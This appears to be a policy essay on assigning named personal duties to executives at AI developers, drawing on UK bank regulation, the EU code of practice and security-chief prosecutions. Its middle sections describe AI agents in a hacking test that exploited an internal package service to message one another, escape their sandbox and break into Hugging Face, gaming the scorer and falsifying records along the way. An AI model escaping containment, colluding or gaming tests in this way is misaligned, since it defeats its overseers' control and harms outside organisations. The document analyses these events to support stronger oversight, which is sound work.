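Independent officers can still be held accountable for their own work, however. The heads of compliance, risk and internal audit at a UK bank mostly check other people's work, but they are senior managers and must take reasonable steps when they do so. The FCA could therefore act against Nair if she never checked Calder's lending model, even though the head of lending decides who gets a loan. The regulators also require a bank to make a senior manager, normally a non-executive director, responsible for protecting the independence of each of the three functions.

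## Which duties would an AI developer have to assign, and to whom?

To create a Senior Managers Regime for AI developers, a regulator would first need a list of duties, which published proposals rarely include. The investor Tsetis has argued that AI leaders should have something personal to lose, which supports the principle without specifying duties. Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI governance is becoming named accountability* describes the UK's approach as spreading beyond the firms its regime covers, but the article is about companies that use AI, not those that build it.

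Some US state officials have called for personal responsibility more bluntly. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its AI agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes him as saying, "The people who create and operate these machines need to accept the responsibility". The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive in its title, although the subpoena requires the company to respond. Florida has sued both OpenAI and Altman over harm that its attorney general attributes to ChatGPT.

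Without a record of who was responsible for what, an official who wants to name somebody will usually name the chief executive, who is sometimes the right person. But Altman may have known nothing about the decisions that let the agents out, and the public does not know who made them. A list of assigned duties would expose some of his colleagues to blame, and it could also clear him of blame for their decisions.

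Direct objections to such a scheme are as scarce as detailed proposals for one, and the closest concern related ideas. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum, interviewed by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, thought it hard to draw a single clear line of responsibility for AI because suppliers, users and governments all have a share. That describes a bank that buys a model well, but it is less persuasive for a developer that trains, tests and releases the model itself. The UK financial firms that opposed a single AI responsibility argued more convincingly that one person cannot oversee everything. A developer would therefore need to divide the duties among several people.

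### The EU's code of practice

The nearest existing rule is the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who is responsible for this risk at every level of the company.

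The code divides the work into four parts. A board committee, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing the risk, including the response to serious incidents, and they assign narrower duties to operational managers. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are good enough. Smaller companies can use simpler versions.

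This design avoids the problem of the federal Chief AI Officers, who promote AI and can also waive the safeguards on it. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A head of safety who depends on the research department for the computing power to run her tests is poorly placed to check that department's work.

The code is still much looser than the UK regime. A company that follows the four-part division can presume it has met this part of the commitment, but it may choose a different division to suit its structure. Several executives can own the risk together, so a head of research and a head of product could share it without ever settling which of them should stop a dangerous test. No regulator approves the people given these duties, and the company pays any fines.

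Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance another way.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could even recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

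The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a press report that the office questioned both companies about agents that had hacked outside organisations, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that much of the Act concerns models on the EU market, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the hacking.

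### Posts that developers have created themselves

Some developers already have senior safety posts that no law required. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Officer, named after the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, the officer approved training and release decisions that the policy covered, handled reports of possible breaches and told the board about serious ones. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Anthropic has revised the policy since then, and the company can change the post without a regulator's permission.

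Anthropic gave the job in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had more authority in the company than an outside recruit would have. But if a chief science officer also directs research, the EU code would call for another executive to do the monitoring.

OpenAI has a Head of Preparedness, who leads its work on measuring dangerous capabilities and developing safeguards against them. But the company gives its main governance roles to groups. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders that assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to "OpenAI leadership". A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. Under its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly relied on internal councils to review its response when a model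 reached a worrying level of capability.

Groups like these can improve a decision, since a biologist and a security engineer will notice different problems. They are less useful for establishing afterwards who was responsible. If the Safety Advisory Group recommends a delay and "leadership" rejects it, a regulator would want to know which leader had the final say.

### A draft list

The list below illustrates what a regulator might prescribe. No government has proposed it. The duties are listed in order from a model's training to its release, except for the last three, which apply throughout.

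| Prescribed responsibility | Suggested holder |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to start a large training run, and on what conditions | Head of research |
| Giving decision-makers accurate and complete safety test results | Head of safety |
| Deciding who inside the company may use an unreleased model, and for what | Head of research |
| Monitoring AI agents during training, testing and internal use | Head of safety |
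| Protecting model weights and research systems | Head of security |
| Deciding whether to release a model | Chief executive |
| Reporting serious incidents to regulators and to anyone harmed | General counsel |
| Approving changes to the safety framework | Chair of the board's safety committee |
| Protecting staff who raise concerns | Chair of the board's safety committee |

The chief executive is responsible for the release decision because he or she normally makes it, even if the organisation chart suggests otherwise. This leaves open whether a safety executive could overrule that decision. The chair of the safety committee approves changes to the framework because executives who want to release a model might otherwise relax a rule that prevents it. UK banks also make a non-executive director responsible for protecting whistleblowers, since a complaint may well be about an executive.

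Six people at each company would hold all nine duties. In a proposal for regulating frontier AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten US companies were building such systems, so the scheme might cover 30 to 60 people in the US. The PRA alone covers thousands of senior posts. A regulator could get to know each of the AI executives well, and the UK's worry about burdening small firms would hardly arise.

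Much depends on the wording. Take the duty to monitor agents. A vague version might make someone "responsible for the safe operation of AI agents". A company with good monitoring of its customer products could claim to have met it while leaving its research tests unwatched. A more precise version would make the head of safety responsible for three things:

- monitoring every training run, test and internal use in which a model can run code or use other tools;
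- making sure that serious alerts reach somebody who can stop the activity, at any hour;
- approving every exception in writing, with a reason.

The written exceptions matter most. If a research team wants to run a test without monitoring, it has to tell the head of safety, who cannot later claim she assumed the test was being monitored.

The duty on test results can also be worded too loosely. Suppose a model gives useful help with a weapon in 3 of 50 attempts. The testers change the instructions, try 50 more times, get no useful help and report only the second set. An executive who is just "responsible for model evaluations" has met that duty, because the evaluations were done. The same executive would clearly have failed a duty to give decision-makers every relevant result, including unfavourable ones and signs that the model cheated.

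Precise wording goes out of date, though. A duty to monitor models that use tools may not cover a future danger that doesn't involve tools. An AI regulator could keep its list of duties broad, as the UK regulators do, and leave the detail to each manager's statement of responsibilities, provided it read the statements and sent back the vague ones.

### Testing the draft on the Hugging Face break-in

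In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no internet access. However, the agents could install software through Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran internally. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in it and exploit it to reach the internet.

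The evaluation organisation METR spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible problems to solve. They were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

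METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so the evidence on what staff knew comes mainly from OpenAI. The company had reason to worry about lawsuits but still published several facts that reflect badly on it. Because it refers to "leaders", "responders" and "an internal team" without naming anyone, the last column below shows who would have held each duty under the draft, not who was at fault.

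| Date in 2026 | What happened | Duty engaged | Holder under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | In training, agents exchanged messages and reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this | Conditions of the training run; monitoring agents | Head of research; head of safety |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrator access to Artifactory. On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop | Monitoring agents; protecting research systems | Head of safety; head of security |
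| 4–7 July | Artifactory failed. Staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed | Protecting research systems, but no duty covers the restart | Head of security for the repair; nobody clearly for the restart |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Monitoring agents; protecting research systems | Head of safety; head of security |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI traced it to its own agents, told Hugging Face and made its role public | Reporting serious incidents | General counsel |

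The clearest failure under the draft is in monitoring. OpenAI already had systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under the precise wording, the head of safety would have had to approve the omission in writing or be in breach of her duty, whereas the vague wording would have let her point to all the places where the monitors were running.

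The draft is weakest on the restart. After the outage, OpenAI's security staff took sensible steps for a break-in: they removed the exposed credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and told the company that makes Artifactory. But the agents had been looking for ways out for weeks and were likely to look for another. Judging that risk required knowledge of how the models behaved, which a different team would normally have.

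Some staff did have part of that knowledge. The people who handled the June alert had linked it to an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance eight days later. OpenAI has not publicly explained why the information did not reach them.

The three executives in the draft could all defend themselves, much as their counterparts at Calder Bank did over the lending model. The head of security might truthfully say that they had repaired the service, the head of research that they had restarted the tests after the repairs, and the head of safety that they had never heard about the message board.

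OpenAI now plans to address the same gap by clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could therefore add a tenth duty to the draft: deciding when a run must stop because agents have bypassed a control, and approving any restart.

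The head of security might be a better choice for this duty than the head of safety, who would have wanted the results of ExploitGym because it was itself a safety test. The head of safety would first have to report in writing what the agents were trying to do. A missing duty is easy to write after an incident, but the next incident may involve a duty that is still missing, which is a reason to include a catch-all as well, like the one on the UK's list of senior posts.

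The incident also involved the duty on test results. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym problem without solving it. METR understood that OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so an agent could have passed by cheating. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had also falsified parts of those records, though only in small tests. An executive who relied on the scores alone could have misjudged what the models could do.

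OpenAI reported its role quickly once it knew, but it took a long time to find out. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay at a week. The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If that rule applied here, OpenAI had until 25 July. It made its role public on 21 July, but according to 高, an EU lawmaker who had led work on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

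If a reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of a problem, the company benefits from noticing late, just as bankers benefited from not knowing what was happening. The reporting duty is therefore only as effective as the duty to monitor for problems.

Other developers would need the same duties. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman who objected that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. An executive could offer the same defence, and its strength would depend on what steps a regulator considered reasonable at the time. OpenAI has not been quite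 consistent about whether it should have responded earlier. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

California filed its suit on 16 November 2026. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He called the break-in one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. To win, he needs to show what the company did, but he may never have to prove who approved the restart on 7 July. A court order or a settlement could still require OpenAI to name the person who approves the next restart.

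### When the decision-maker is hard to name

Releasing a major model is usually a joint decision by research, product, security and safety executives, several of whom may be able to delay it. The draft makes the chief executive answerable for the release and the head of safety answerable for the accuracy of the test results. If the chief executive releases a model after the head of safety has reported a serious danger, he is responsible. If she leaves the danger out of her report, she is mostly responsible, unless he had reason to doubt the report and did not ask about it.

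Some companies put two people in charge of the same duty, as Anthropic did in its 2024 policy for decisions about safeguards. Australia's rule of joint accountability suits these companies better than the British limits on sharing a duty.

Duties are harder to assign when a founder controls the company. Suppose a founder owns most of the voting shares, has given a colleague the title of chief executive and still decides by telephone when each model is released. If duties were assigned by job title, the colleague would be held responsible. In April 2026 the PRA extended its rules to controllers who help to run a firm, and an AI regulator could likewise require the founder to hold the release duty. The regulator would need emails and messages to prove the founder's influence, since the minutes would probably show the colleague deciding.

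Research can also lack an owner altogether, because one team may train a model and another test it, on computers that a third maintains. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that a small number of OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. The danger can also pass from one project to another. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access.

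A developer could prevent most of this by refusing computing power to any large run without a named owner. Owners need not be senior managers, but each would report to one, and the head of research would be responsible for anything unclaimed. The head of security would remain responsible for the shared systems. Researchers would have some extra paperwork, but only for experiments above a certain size or with access to tools.

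A parent company abroad creates a different difficulty. An American developer might serve British customers through a London subsidiary whose director handles sales and has never attended a meeting about training models. Naming that director would give the regulator little more than a contact. The EU has a similar problem with the authorised representatives that foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint there. These representatives keep documents and deal with the AI Office but do not run the company.

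The UK regime covers senior managers who live abroad, and it includes a designated role for people elsewhere in a corporate group who have significant influence over the British firm. The same approach could cover a head of research in San Francisco. But a bank needs a British licence, whereas an AI developer can serve British customers over the internet without one. Parliament would first have to require AI developers to name their real decision-makers as a condition of access to the British market. Even then, a ban from senior posts in Britain would have little effect on someone who works in California. California or the US government could impose a far more serious ban.

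## Does the named person have the power to stop a release?

Some executives might be unable to carry out the duties the draft list assigns them. The head of safety, for example, needs computing power and engineers to monitor tests, but other executives usually allocate both. A regulator can hold one person accountable for an outcome while somebody else controls the budget, the timetable and the decision.

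Tarn, an invented AI developer, has made its head of safety, Helen Brandt, responsible for "model safety". She asks for six weeks to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The chief executive has promised the model to customers in two weeks, and the head of research has given the spare chips to another project. Brandt runs a third of her tests, finds nothing alarming and reports that the results are incomplete. Tarn releases the model on schedule, and somebody uses it to make a biological weapon.

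A regulator could punish Brandt, since model safety was her job. That would be unfair, and it would not give the next head of safety any more time. But if the regulator judges her by whether she took reasonable steps, she has a good defence, because she did what a person with two weeks and few chips could do. The chief executive says he left safety to her, so nobody may be punished. A company could therefore protect its leaders by giving the most dangerous duties to somebody with very little power.

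### Five powers and their price

| Power | What Brandt could do with it | What it costs Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| A veto or a delay | Stop a release, permanently or for a fixed time | Lost sales and lost ground to rivals, even when she is wrong |
| Her own computing power and staff | Run the tests without asking the head of research | Chips and engineers that could have built or run products |
| Direct access to the board | Warn the directors without the chief executive's permission | Little money, but he no longer controls what they hear |
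| Protection from dismissal | Refuse a request without losing her job | Difficulty in removing a head of safety who is bad at it |
| A right to put dissent on record | Show later what she advised, and when | A document that a court may read |

A veto is the most burdensome option for Tarn. If nothing goes out without Brandt's signature, she shares the blame for every release, and her colleagues may stop looking for problems because finding them is her job. A power to delay is less burdensome. For example, she might be able to hold a release for 30 days, after which the chief executive could go ahead only by giving the board written reasons. Tarn would then lose at most 30 days to any one objection, and the chief executive would still be responsible for the decision.

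Brandt would need several of these powers together. A right to delay is of little use if the chief executive can immediately dismiss her, and without chips to run tests she has no results to base an objection on. EU data protection officers, for instance, have job protection but no veto. The powers would also have to cover internal tests, like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Two security chiefs

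There is little record of heads of AI safety being held personally liable, but there is some for corporate security chiefs, who also must prevent rare and serious failures on a budget that other people set. Two American cases have shaped how security chiefs see their own legal risk.

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating the company over a data breach. According to the appeal court's opinion, *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), hackers downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people in another breach in October 2016. Sullivan and his staff tracked the hackers down, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement that described the theft as research.

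Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement, but not the general counsel. Nobody told the FTC, and Sullivan kept approving statements to it that the data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired him and made the breach public.

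In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

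Sullivan argued on appeal that the trial judge should have told the jury it could not convict him for staying silent unless he personally had a duty to inform the FTC. The appeal court did not decide the point, because Uber did have such a duty and the court saw no reasonable way the jury could have convicted him without also finding that he had made Uber break it. A regulator that assigned incident reporting to a named executive would leave less room for this argument.

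Sullivan had some power at Uber. He was its deputy general counsel as well as its security chief, and he testified to the FTC on its behalf. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* quotes him as admitting that his voice "was actually heard inside the company", unlike that of many security executives. Dozens of security chiefs nevertheless argued that he was a scapegoat. His conviction is fairly easy to defend, but it is harder to defend prosecuting him and not his boss, Kalanick. Orrick called Kalanick "at least as culpable" and asked why he had faced no charges, and the prosecutor declined to answer.

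The case against Timothy Brown was more directly about security. Russian intelligence had tampered with SolarWinds software updates and used them to get into at least nine US federal agencies and 100 companies. Brown was a vice president and the company's most senior security official at the time. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and SolarWinds, accusing them of misleading investors.

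According to Jenner & Block's *The SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud*, the SEC alleged that Brown, the CISO, knew of critical weaknesses while SolarWinds publicly praised its security. He had also praised it on a podcast and in a blog post, and had signed internal certifications that the company's controls were strong. Brown could warn and recommend, but executives above him signed the company's SEC filings and had the final say on spending.

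Some of the SEC's evidence came from Brown's internal presentations, in which he told colleagues that the company was vulnerable. An official who can't fix a problem can do little except warn people about it, and Brown's warnings helped the SEC argue that he had known about the weaknesses. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports an industry fear that the SEC would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and so discourage security chiefs from writing weaknesses down. Brandt would face the same problem if she used a right to record her dissent. The record would protect her best if a regulator treated a prompt written warning as evidence that she had done her job.

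A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, calling many of the boasts "corporate puffery", but let the claims about a security statement on the company's website proceed. In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had agreed a settlement, but in November the SEC dropped the case permanently instead. Freshfields, a law firm, noted that SolarWinds and Brown had agreed not to claim their legal fees. The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the dismissal did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Security chiefs therefore learned little about the limits of their liability.

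### What liability did to the job

In Splunk's survey of 650 security chiefs, *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), 78% said they were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. Brown said in CyberScoop's *SolarWinds CISO says security execs are ‘nervous’ about individual liability* that while SolarWinds was responding to the hack, about 20% of his brain was on liability when it should have been on protecting the company.

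The effect on recruitment looks smaller. In a survey by the security company BlackFog, seven in ten security chiefs said news of individual liability had worsened their opinion of the job. But only 15% thought the possibility of prosecution would deter people from taking it, according to Security Magazine, and about half thought it would make the profession more accountable. Splunk and BlackFog both sell security products, and worried security chiefs probably buy more of them, so the figures for anxiety may be a little high.

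If liability persuaded companies to give security chiefs more power, the anxiety it causes might be worth it. BlackFog found that 41% of respondents thought their boards took security more seriously because of that liability, but only 10% said this support had led to a larger budget. Companies seem to have found it easier to insure security chiefs than to give them larger budgets. The share covered by their company's directors' and officers' policy rose from 40% to 70% in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Execs Get Insurance, Legal Counsel Perks Amid Higher Risks* (2025).

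In an earlier survey by Splunk, 21% of security chiefs said that someone had pressured them not to report a compliance problem. AI is now widening the gap between their duties and their means of carrying them out, since 96% of those in Splunk's 2026 survey are responsible for AI governance. Proofpoint (2026), another security vendor, found that 79% of security chiefs thought their companies had not devoted enough resources or expertise to AI risk.

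### When should a compliance officer pay?

Compliance officers at US financial firms check other people's work. In 2023 the SEC's head of enforcement, Gurbir Grewal, said the agency generally acted against those who had taken part in misconduct, misled regulators or failed wholesale to do their jobs. Wholesale failure is the hardest to judge, because an officer with no staff and one who doesn't care may leave the same checks undone.

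FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, said in a 2022 notice that it presumes a chief compliance officer's role is advisory. It will charge a compliance chief with failing to supervise only if the firm gave that officer supervisory duties and the officer did not carry them out reasonably. Factors that weigh against a charge include too little staff or budget, a confusing overlap with someone else's duties, and a good-faith effort to take the problem to the firm's leaders.

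Brandt would probably be safe under FINRA's approach, as she should be. Its weakness is that the parties argue about how much power she had after the harm, when Tarn has a strong incentive to exaggerate her power. The UK regulators ask for a statement of responsibilities beforehand, but a statement that lists duties without the means to perform them would not settle the argument either. An AI regulator could require the statement to list both the duties and the means.

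### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Few AI companies have promised their safety staff such specific resources.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI never kept that promise, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team received far less in the quarterly budgets and that the leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to requests for comment. The sources were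 anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

The other leader was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on OpenAI's board. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned to the job. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Kahn's sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Most of them thought the shortage got worse after he lost that influence, though one said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team had to rely on his influence to get chips the company had publicly promised it.

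Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his disagreements with the leadership over priorities had reached a "breaking point" (quoted in BTW Media). OpenAI disbanded the team, which was down to about 25 people, and moved its work into "broader research efforts" (Goldman, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models in development and less theory, so the dispute may have been partly about which safety research should get computing power.

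The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 5% a year for four years or, for example, 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. On the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing before disbanding it and still not have missed a deadline. A useful promise would specify how many chips the team gets each quarter and who can refuse a request.

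### Departures and delays

More safety staff then left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) had named eight of them by August 2024, including another co-founder, John Schulman. OpenAI moved its first Head of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to different work in July 2024, and was advertising the post again in December 2025. People change jobs for many reasons, and both Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, a rival that also does safety research. But frequent changes make it harder to hold anyone accountable, because the person who tested a model may have left long before it causes harm.

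Resigning is also an expensive way to object. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, so explaining in public why they disagreed with a release could have cost them a great deal of money. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would change it.

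It is hard to find a public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a head of safety, acting alone, delayed a model. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, saying it needed more safety tests, and the company released it in August. He did not say who had asked for the tests, so the delay is better evidence that a chief executive can postpone a release than that a safety lead can. But a safety lead's successful objection may never become public. A regulator could find out more by requiring each developer to log every request for a delay, who made it and who refused it.

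### Should the chief executive answer by default?

Some security chiefs call Sullivan a scapegoat, and their objection applies to any scheme of this kind, because the company chooses who holds a duty and may choose someone expendable. One reply is to leave liability with the chief executive unless he or she has handed over the necessary power in writing. The consequences of a vague delegation then fall on the person best able to make it clear. At Tarn, the chief executive would answer for the rushed release. Brandt would answer for it only if he had signed a document giving her control over the date and enough chips to finish her tests.

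At Uber, the rule would have held Kalanick accountable, because he knew about the agreement with the hackers. It should not have held Khosrowshahi accountable for what Sullivan hid from him, so chief executives would still need a defence of having taken reasonable steps. Nor should a lack of power or budget have excused Sullivan for lying to a regulator, because people can be responsible for their own honesty without either. Likewise, if the SEC had proved that Brown knowingly made false statements, he should have answered for them even if his superiors had refused him all the money he asked for.

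OpenAI's superalignment team is a harder case because the company had put its promise in writing, including a number. A chief executive could have used that document as proof that the team had what it needed. A written handover should therefore lapse when the company doesn't honour it. Suppose Tarn's document promises Brandt 5,000 chips and she gets 1,500. Responsibility for the missing tests could return to the chief executive on the day she reports the shortfall to him and the board. That would give her a reason to report it quickly and him a reason to find the chips.

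A chief executive might also delegate all responsibility for AI risk to an ambitious junior employee who wants the title. The UK's conduct rule on delegation partly addresses this. A regulator that had to approve the appointment could also ask the candidate what she would do if the chief executive refused to move a launch date.

A rule about blame does not by itself give anyone the power to stop a release. A chief executive who thinks a launch is worth the risk can accept the liability and go ahead, and he may be especially willing if he expects a rival to launch first. Brandt would still need the power to delay a release for 30 days. If he overruled her on day 31, the board would have her objection and his reasons, and could still stop him.

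## What are reasonable steps when experts disagree about the risk?

If a regulator took action against Tarn's chief executive or its head of safety, Helen Brandt, either would argue that they had taken reasonable steps. UK financial regulators have explained at some length what that phrase means, though they have applied it in very few published cases. The standard works well when competent people broadly agree on what a careful manager would have done, but at an AI developer they may not even agree on whether the danger is real.

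### The competent manager

Under the FCA rulebook chapter *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, reasonable steps are those that a competent senior manager would have taken at that time, in the individual's position, with the same responsibilities and "in all the circumstances". The individual doesn't have to match the best in the industry. The test also takes account of the conditions they worked under, so Brandt's shortage of time and chips would count in her favour.

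The FCA lists 18 considerations for applying this test. The PRA (2026) has similar lists in its guidance for banks. Neither regulator treats these lists as complete. The table groups the main considerations and adds questions that an AI regulator might ask Brandt about the release at Tarn.

| What the regulators consider | What Brandt might have to answer |
|---|---|
| What she knew, and what someone in her post ought to have known | Had you read about similar incidents at other developers? |
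| Whether she examined and challenged the information she received | Did you ask how many times the testers ran the test? |
| Her own expertise, and whether she sought independent advice where it ran out | Which biologist checked the results? |
| How she delegated | Did the person running the tests have the skill and the time? |
| Her part in joint decisions | Had you read the papers before the release meeting? |
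| What else she could have done, and how quickly | Could you have asked for a release to fewer customers? |
| Whether her area had enough resources | When did you ask for more chips, and whom did you ask? |
| Whether she followed the company's procedures, where that was appropriate | Did you depart from the safety framework, and why? |
| How long she had been in the post, and the quality of the handover | What did your predecessor warn you about? |

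Because the standard covers what a manager "ought to have known", it becomes stricter as an industry learns. The PRA lists awareness of outside developments, including key risks, among the steps that can help a manager's case. A head of safety who left agents unmonitored in a hacking test in May 2026 could perhaps have said that nobody expected them to break out, but a counterpart at another developer who did the same after the Hugging Face break-in that July could not.

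The FCA will not discipline a manager for what someone she delegated work to did wrong if she followed the delegation rule in the FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* (2016), and it does not act against managers simply because something failed in their area. But she must keep an appropriate level of understanding of the delegated work. If she is not an expert in it, she must get an adequate explanation from someone who is.

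The PRA says it does not intend to apply standards "with the benefit of hindsight". The FCA goes a little further, saying that a person who assessed the available information with due care, reached a reasonable conclusion and acted on it has not broken the conduct rules. Two executives could therefore read the same test results and make opposite decisions without either breaking the conduct rules.

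The regulators will find this promise hard to keep. Their investigators already know what went wrong when they search the emails for anyone who predicted it, and they will probably find someone. The same inboxes may hold 200 equally worried emails about things that never happened, but nobody has a reason to look for those. A fair investigator would read some of them too, to see how Brandt could have told the one correct warning from the rest.

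### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* identifies this as the first case under the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers. Jes Staley's first fine, in 2018, was for breaking a rule that also covers junior staff. The PRA used a conduct rule against Abarca rather than the duty of responsibility, but both depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps.

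The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the case in detail. TSB had once belonged to Lloyds and still ran on Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own system. SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, would build, test and run this version with the help of 85 other suppliers. TSB had no direct contracts with those suppliers. Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, which he knew well because he had run its Spanish arm before joining TSB.

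TSB moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that some of the problems came from faults that testing had missed. That month, the bank's risk department warned the board that TSB still could not see all the risks in the service SABIS would provide. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could manage the rest of the move.

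On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the main migration, SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. The letter described the tests so far, acknowledged that a few remained and said SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. SABIS had asked its four critical suppliers for written confirmation only the day before, and three had replied. Nearly all of these assurances, including SABIS's own, came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests.

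On 17 April Abarca told the board in one written paragraph that SABIS was ready, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the confirmation letter, so the directors could not see how much of it was about the future.

TSB made the move that weekend. The data arrived safely, but many customers could not use their accounts online, by telephone or in a branch. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible.

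The PRA's criticisms amount to a list of things Abarca should have asked for:

- a formal reassessment of SABIS after the early services went wrong;
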